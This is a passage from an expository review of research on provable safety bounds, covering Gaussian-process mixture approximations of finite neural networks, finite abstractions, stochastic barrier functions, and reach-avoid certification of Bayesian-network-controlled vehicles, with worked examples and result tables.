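The 2018 work treated a neural network as a Gaussian process without knowing the error this introduced. *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (Adams, Patanè, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2026) gives a way to bound that error for trained networks of any finite size. The method approximates the distribution of a network's outputs at a finite set of inputs with a mixture, a weighted combination of several normal distributions that can have more than one peak.

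If the weights are normally distributed, the first layer's output for a given input is also normally distributed before the activation function. The activation function turns it into a distribution with no simple formula. The method therefore replaces the normal distribution with a limited number of points, each with its own probability, and passes every point through the activation function. Each point produces a normal distribution in the next layer, and together these form a mixture. The method merges similar components to keep their number manageable, then repeats the process for the next layer.

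Adams and colleagues measured the error by the 2-Wasserstein distance. If two distributions are pictured as piles of sand, this is the square root of the average squared distance that the sand travels under the best plan for rearranging one pile into the other. A small value guarantees that the means and the overall spread are close. At every layer, they added the errors from using points and merging components, then multiplied the total by a limit on how much the layer can stretch distances. They also proved that the final bound can be made as small as desired by using enough points and components.

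They tested this with ten points per component and no more than five components in most of the networks. The values below are relative to the typical size of the network's output, so 1 means an error as large as the typical output.

| Network | Estimated error | Proven bound |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one layer of 128 neurons | 0.0006 | 0.05 |
| MNIST, two layers of 128 neurons | 0.0013 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10, two Bayesian layers of 128 neurons after a fixed network | 0.049 | 2.36 |
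| MNIST, one layer of 64 neurons with dropout | 0.28 | 0.94 |

The proven bound on the approximation's error is much larger than the estimated error. It is about 350 times larger for the two-layer MNIST network, and for CIFAR-10 it is too large to be useful. The gap grows with depth because the bound multiplies the error from earlier layers by the most that each new layer could stretch it. Dropout adds a separate difficulty because its output distributions have many peaks. Allowing 10,000 components instead of ten, with a hundred points each, reduced the bound for the dropout network from 0.94 to 0.36.

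The method also helps with choosing a prior. Under the usual prior, a deep network tends to produce nearly flat functions before it has seen any data, which is rarely what a user expects. Adams and colleagues adjusted the prior until the network resembled a Gaussian process with suitably wavy functions. In their hardest one-dimensional test, this reduced the relative distance between the two from 0.69 to 0.43 for a network with two layers of 128 neurons, while an earlier method reached 0.53. Networks with such priors also made better predictions on four standard datasets, although the Gaussian process itself still did slightly better.

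The main limitation for safety is that the results cover only a finite set of inputs. A guarantee against adversarial examples has to cover every point in a region, and Adams and colleagues left that extension to future research.

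## Guarantees for systems that move and are controlled

The position of a vehicle can be divided into cells, as Bortolussi and colleagues did with molecule counts, but a guarantee needs a bound on the error this introduces. Laurenti began working on such bounds as a doctoral student at Oxford and published a conference paper on them in 2017 with Alessandro Abate, Kwiatkowska, Cardelli and others. They became central to his work after he moved to Delft.

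Abate had moved from Delft to Oxford. He was an assistant professor at the Delft Center for Systems and Control from 2009 to 2013, before Laurenti arrived, and is now Professor of Verification and Control at Oxford and deputy head of its computer science department (Abate's biographical sketch, *Alessandro Abate*). Morteza Lahijanian came from robotics and motion planning. After leaving Oxford in 2018, he joined the University of Colorado Boulder, where he has been an associate professor of aerospace engineering sciences since 2025 (University of Colorado Boulder's *Morteza Lahijanian*).

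*A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) compares the two main methods in this field on a very simple system. Its state is a single number, such as a vehicle's sideways position in a lane, and changes at each step by a normally distributed random amount with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The system starts between −0.25 and 0.25 and must stay between −1 and 1 for ten steps. From the worst starting point, it does so with a probability of 98.84%, and the comparison measures how much of that probability each method can prove.

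### Dividing the space into cells

The first method is finite abstraction, which replaces a continuous system with a model that has finitely many states and accounts for the error. Cauchi, Laurenti and colleagues (2019), in *Efficiency through Uncertainty*, developed a version for systems that a controller steers by switching between several modes, such as two settings of an engine. It works as follows:

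1. Divide the permitted region into cells, and add one state for everything outside it. The model can never leave that state.
2. For each mode and each pair of cells, find the lowest and highest probability of moving from the first cell to the second in one step.
3. Work backwards from the last step, as in the earlier vehicle example. At each step, assume the worst probabilities within these ranges and choose the mode that does best against them.
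4. If the resulting lower and upper bounds are too far apart, use smaller cells.

The second step produces ranges because the probability depends on where in the cell the system is. In the lane, a vehicle at 0.8 has a 2.3% chance of crossing the edge at the next step, and a vehicle at 0.9 has a 15.9% chance, so the range for a cell from 0.8 to 0.9 is 2.3% to 15.9%. If the cell ends at 0.85 instead, the upper figure falls to 6.7%.

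These extremes are harder to find in more dimensions, so Cauchi and colleagues rotate and stretch the space until the noise is equally strong in every direction, then lay the grid over it. The probability of landing in a cell is then a product of one-dimensional normal probabilities, whose highest and lowest values are quick to compute.

The result is an interval Markov decision process, a finite model with choices of action in which each transition probability can take any value in an interval. For example, if a model has one safe cell and one unsafe state, and the chance of becoming unsafe is between 0.02 and 0.05 per step, then the chance of becoming unsafe within two steps is between 1 − 0.98² = 0.0396 and 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975.

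With more cells, the worst-case probabilities have to add up to one. Suppose that a vehicle near the edge has a 50–70% chance of getting clear, a 10–30% chance of staying near the edge and a 10–25% chance of a collision. The algorithm first assigns each outcome its minimum, which uses up 70%. It then assigns the remaining 30 percentage points, starting with the most dangerous outcome. Adding 15 points to collision brings it to its maximum, and the other 15 go to staying near the edge. The worst case is therefore a 25% chance of a collision, a 25% chance of staying near the edge and a 50% chance of getting clear.

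Cauchi and colleagues compared their interval method with FAUST², an existing tool that uses single probabilities and keeps the error as a separate term. The test system had two dimensions and had to stay inside a square for two steps. The interval method's error is the largest gap between its upper and lower bounds on the probability of success.

| Cells | Time, intervals | Error, intervals | Time, FAUST² | Error, FAUST² |
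|---|---|---|---|---|
| 361 | 29 seconds | 0.211 | 137 seconds | 1 |
| 1,444 | 511 seconds | 0.109 | 1,202 seconds | 1 |
| 3,721 | 3,973 seconds | 0.068 | 7,538 seconds | 0.832 |

An error of 1 means that the tool has proved nothing, so the improvement is large. The interval method's error also stays under control over longer periods, whereas FAUST²'s error keeps growing with the number of steps. But using ten times as many cells, which reduced the error to about a third, took 137 times as long, or over an hour for a problem with only two dimensions and two steps.

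Cauchi and colleagues also ran the method on systems with up to 11 dimensions, using cells half as wide as the safe region. The largest system took about seven hours, and its bounds were only 0.003 apart. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they reported only the gap, which is also small when both bounds are close to zero.

In another test, the controller had to reach a target without touching an obstacle, with no time limit. The abstraction had 3,612 states, and computing it and the controller took about 90 minutes. The cells were smaller inside the target and the obstacle. A more efficient rule would be to refine the cells with the loosest bounds, wherever they are. Laurenti and Lahijanian say that how best to divide the space is still an open question.

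### Barrier functions

The second method needs no cells. A stochastic barrier function is a function *B* of the state whose expected growth bounds the probability of reaching unsafe states. It must meet four conditions:

- *B* is never negative.
- *B* is at least 1 on every unsafe state.
- *B* is at most *a* on every initial state.
- From any safe state, the expected value of *B* rises by at most *c* in one step.

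The probability of becoming unsafe within *T* steps is then at most *a* + *cT*. If each of many runs stops as soon as it becomes unsafe, the average of *B* after *T* steps is at most *a* + *cT*. *B* is at least 1 for every unsafe run and at least 0 for the others, so the share of unsafe runs cannot exceed that average. With *a* = 0.01, *c* = 0.001 and *T* = 20, the bound is 0.03.

For the vehicle in its lane, *B*(*x*) = *x*² works. It equals 1 at both edges and is at most 0.25² = 0.0625 at the start. Each random push raises its expected value by 0.1² = 0.01, wherever the vehicle is. The chance of leaving the lane within ten steps is therefore at most 0.0625 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.1625, so the vehicle stays in the lane with a probability of at least 83.75%.

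This takes one line of arithmetic, and a computer can hardly improve on it:

| Method | Proven probability of staying safe |
|---|---|
| Barrier, polynomial of degree 4 | 82.75% |
| Barrier, polynomial of degree 12 or 16 | 83.86% |
| Barrier, neural network | 80.2% |
| Abstraction, 20 cells | 75.1% |
| Abstraction, 100 cells | 97.5% |
| True probability | 98.84% |

Laurenti and Lahijanian also list a result of only 0.1% for polynomials of degree 2. The software that searched for the polynomial must be the cause, since *x*² has degree 2 and gives a far better result.

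The barriers stop at about 84% because *c* is the fastest growth anywhere in the safe region, and the bound adds it at every step. A vehicle in the middle of the lane has practically no chance of leaving it at the next step, but the bound adds the same *c* as for a vehicle at the edge. Mazouz and colleagues loosened this restriction by using a separate polynomial for each step.

### What the unifying paper proves

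In a 2026 paper in *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control*, Laurenti and Lahijanian showed that barrier functions and abstractions both approximate the same backward calculation. Researchers had usually treated the two methods as unrelated. Barrier functions come from the theory of random processes, and abstractions come from model checking.

It is the same calculation used for the vehicle's collision table, but with infinitely many states, so no computer can carry it out exactly. Let *V*ₖ(*x*) be the probability that a system in state *x* at step *k* becomes unsafe by the final step *H*. Then *V*ₕ is 1 on unsafe states and 0 on safe ones.

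A barrier function replaces *V*ₕ with a function that is nowhere smaller, and replaces each backward step with the addition of *c*. An abstraction replaces every *V*ₖ with a function that is constant on each cell and at least as high as the worst value there. Neither replacement can underestimate the risk, so both methods give valid bounds.

Laurenti and Lahijanian also proved that, as the cells shrink, the abstraction's bound converges to the highest safety probability any controller can achieve, and the controller it produces becomes optimal. They assumed a uniform grid on a box-shaped safe region and transition probabilities that change smoothly enough with the state and the action. Barriers with a constant *c* have no such guarantee in general. The two also showed that the best controller needs only the present state and the time as inputs, and never needs to randomize its actions.

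Abstraction needs a lot of computation to be precise. It solves a small optimisation problem for every cell at every step, and the number of cells grows rapidly as dimensions are added, a problem known as state-space explosion. A barrier needs just one optimisation problem, which can be solved efficiently when the system's equations are polynomials.

Barriers still require a lot of computation for large systems, because the number of terms in a polynomial also grows very quickly with the dimension, as does the work of checking that a neural network is a valid barrier. Barriers are also awkward for designing a controller, because the right choice of each depends on the other. Most methods alternate between improving the barrier and the controller, whereas an abstraction produces the controller as part of the same calculation.

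### When the model is learned from data

The work described so far assumes that the engineer knows the equations of motion. *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021) considers a vehicle whose motion a Bayesian neural network has learned from data. The network predicts the next state from the current state and the controller's action, then uses that prediction as its next input. The vehicle must reach a goal within a set number of steps while avoiding obstacles.

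The algorithm divides the space into cells and gives every cell in the goal the value 1. Working backwards from the goal, it chooses a threshold for each remaining cell and uses the method from the work on probabilistic safety to find boxes of weights with which the network carries the whole cell into cells whose value is at least that threshold. The cell's new value is the threshold multiplied by the posterior probability of these boxes, with a small deduction for extreme noise. This value is a lower bound on the probability of success.

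In the first experiments, Wicker and colleagues compared the bounds with simulations from starting points close to the goal. A simulated hovercraft succeeded in all 100 runs, but the proven probability of success was only 67%. Training the controller to raise the bound as well as reach the goal increased the proven probability to 97%. The researchers also applied the method to a car with 25 dimensions, but only to check that a single action did not take it further from the goal.

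Laurenti was in Delft by the time of the follow-up, *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2023). The paper concerns a small object that two forces push around a plane, so its state has four dimensions, two for position and two for velocity. For three arrangements of obstacles, the table compares an ordinary learned controller with one that the algorithm computed to maximize the bound.

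| Obstacles | Controller | Success in simulation | Average proven bound | Cells with a bound above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Learned | 78.9% | 21.2% | 63.9% |
| One | Computed | 94% | 78.9% | 80.8% |
| Three | Learned | 80.5% | 19.2% | 48.4% |
| Three | Computed | 94% | 59.7% | 62.4% |
| Zigzag course | Learned | 81.5% | 18.9% | 19.3% |
| Zigzag course | Computed | 100% | 71.0% | 91.0% |

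The computed controllers have better proven bounds and also perform better in simulation, which is good evidence that the bound is a useful target for design. The remaining gap between the simulated results and the proven bounds is harder to interpret, because the bound is an average over the whole space, including places from which success is unlikely. Proving the bounds for 50 steps took six hours on 90 processor cores, and computing a controller took eight hours.

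A higher bound can also come from a more confident model. With one obstacle and the learned controller, the average bound was 39.9% for a network trained by variational inference and 21.2% for one trained by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Wicker and colleagues attribute the difference to variational inference's tendency to understate uncertainty. As with probabilistic safety, the bound applies only to the approximate posterior, so an overconfident posterior makes the vehicle look safer than it is.

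A similar problem arises because the model draws new weights from the posterior at every step, although a real vehicle obeys the same physics throughout. Suppose the networks disagree about a constant sideways drift, with a standard deviation of one centimetre per step. After 50 steps, the uncertainty in the vehicle's sideways position should be 50 centimetres, but redrawing the drift at each step makes the errors largely cancel, leaving only about 7 centimetres.

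Working independently at IST Austria, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) wanted a stronger guarantee than a probability. In *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, they argued that 99.9% safety is not enough if millions of vehicles are on the road, and that a guarantee for a limited number of steps does not cover the time afterwards. They looked for a set of states that contains every starting point and no unsafe state, and that the system can never leave. They used a second neural network to describe this set, and if a checking program found a counterexample, they retrained that network on it and checked again. They also restricted the Bayesian network to weights for which the proof works, discarding any other weights it sampled.

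The conclusion is much stronger, but it depends on much stronger assumptions. In their setting, the Bayesian network is the controller, and the engineer knows exactly how the vehicle responds to it, without any noise. If normally distributed noise can push the vehicle out of a limited safe region from any point, no such set exists inside that region, and the probability of staying safe forever is zero. For a vehicle in gusty wind, one can therefore prove at most a probability of staying safe for a limited time.

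### Faster software and uncertain noise

Much of the computing time goes into solving the interval model. Frederik Mathiesen, a doctoral candidate in Delft, wrote a program for this with Lahijanian and Laurenti. At each step, the worst case for one cell does not depend on the worst case for any other, so the program can use a graphics processor to work on many cells at once. In *IntervalMDP.jl*, Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2024) tested it on 35 models from the literature. The largest took 30 seconds on a graphics processor and 372 seconds on an ordinary processor. PRISM needed 1,235 seconds, and an earlier tool by Lahijanian needed 6,865. TU Delft also lists a companion package by Mathiesen from January 2025, IntervalMDPAbstractions.jl.

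The program makes many existing problems practical, but they still grow just as fast with each added dimension. With ten cells per axis, every extra dimension multiplies the number of cells by ten, so running 41 times as fast as PRISM allows fewer than two extra dimensions in the same time.

More computing power also does not correct a wrong model. If the random pushes in the lane actually have a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 0.1, the probability of staying safe falls from 98.84% to about 80%, well below the proven 97.5%. *Efficient Strategy Synthesis for Switched Stochastic Systems with Distributional Uncertainty* (2022), by Laurenti, Lahijanian and others, addresses this problem for systems whose noise distribution is uncertain. *Data-Driven Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Nonlinear Disturbances* (2024) uses data to handle disturbances that the engineer does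 not know in advance.

*Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance* (2025) works forwards in time instead. Like the method of Adams and colleagues for neural networks, it replaces a distribution, here that of the system's state, with a finite number of points. It moves these points through the equations of motion, then bounds the Wasserstein distance between the result and the true distribution, even when the starting distribution is uncertain. The bounds cover both limited and unlimited periods, and the tests include a model of a steered car and a ten-dimensional nonlinear system. However, a small Wasserstein distance does not by itself rule out a high risk of collision, because if much of the probability lies just inside the edge of the safe region, a tiny shift can move it outside.
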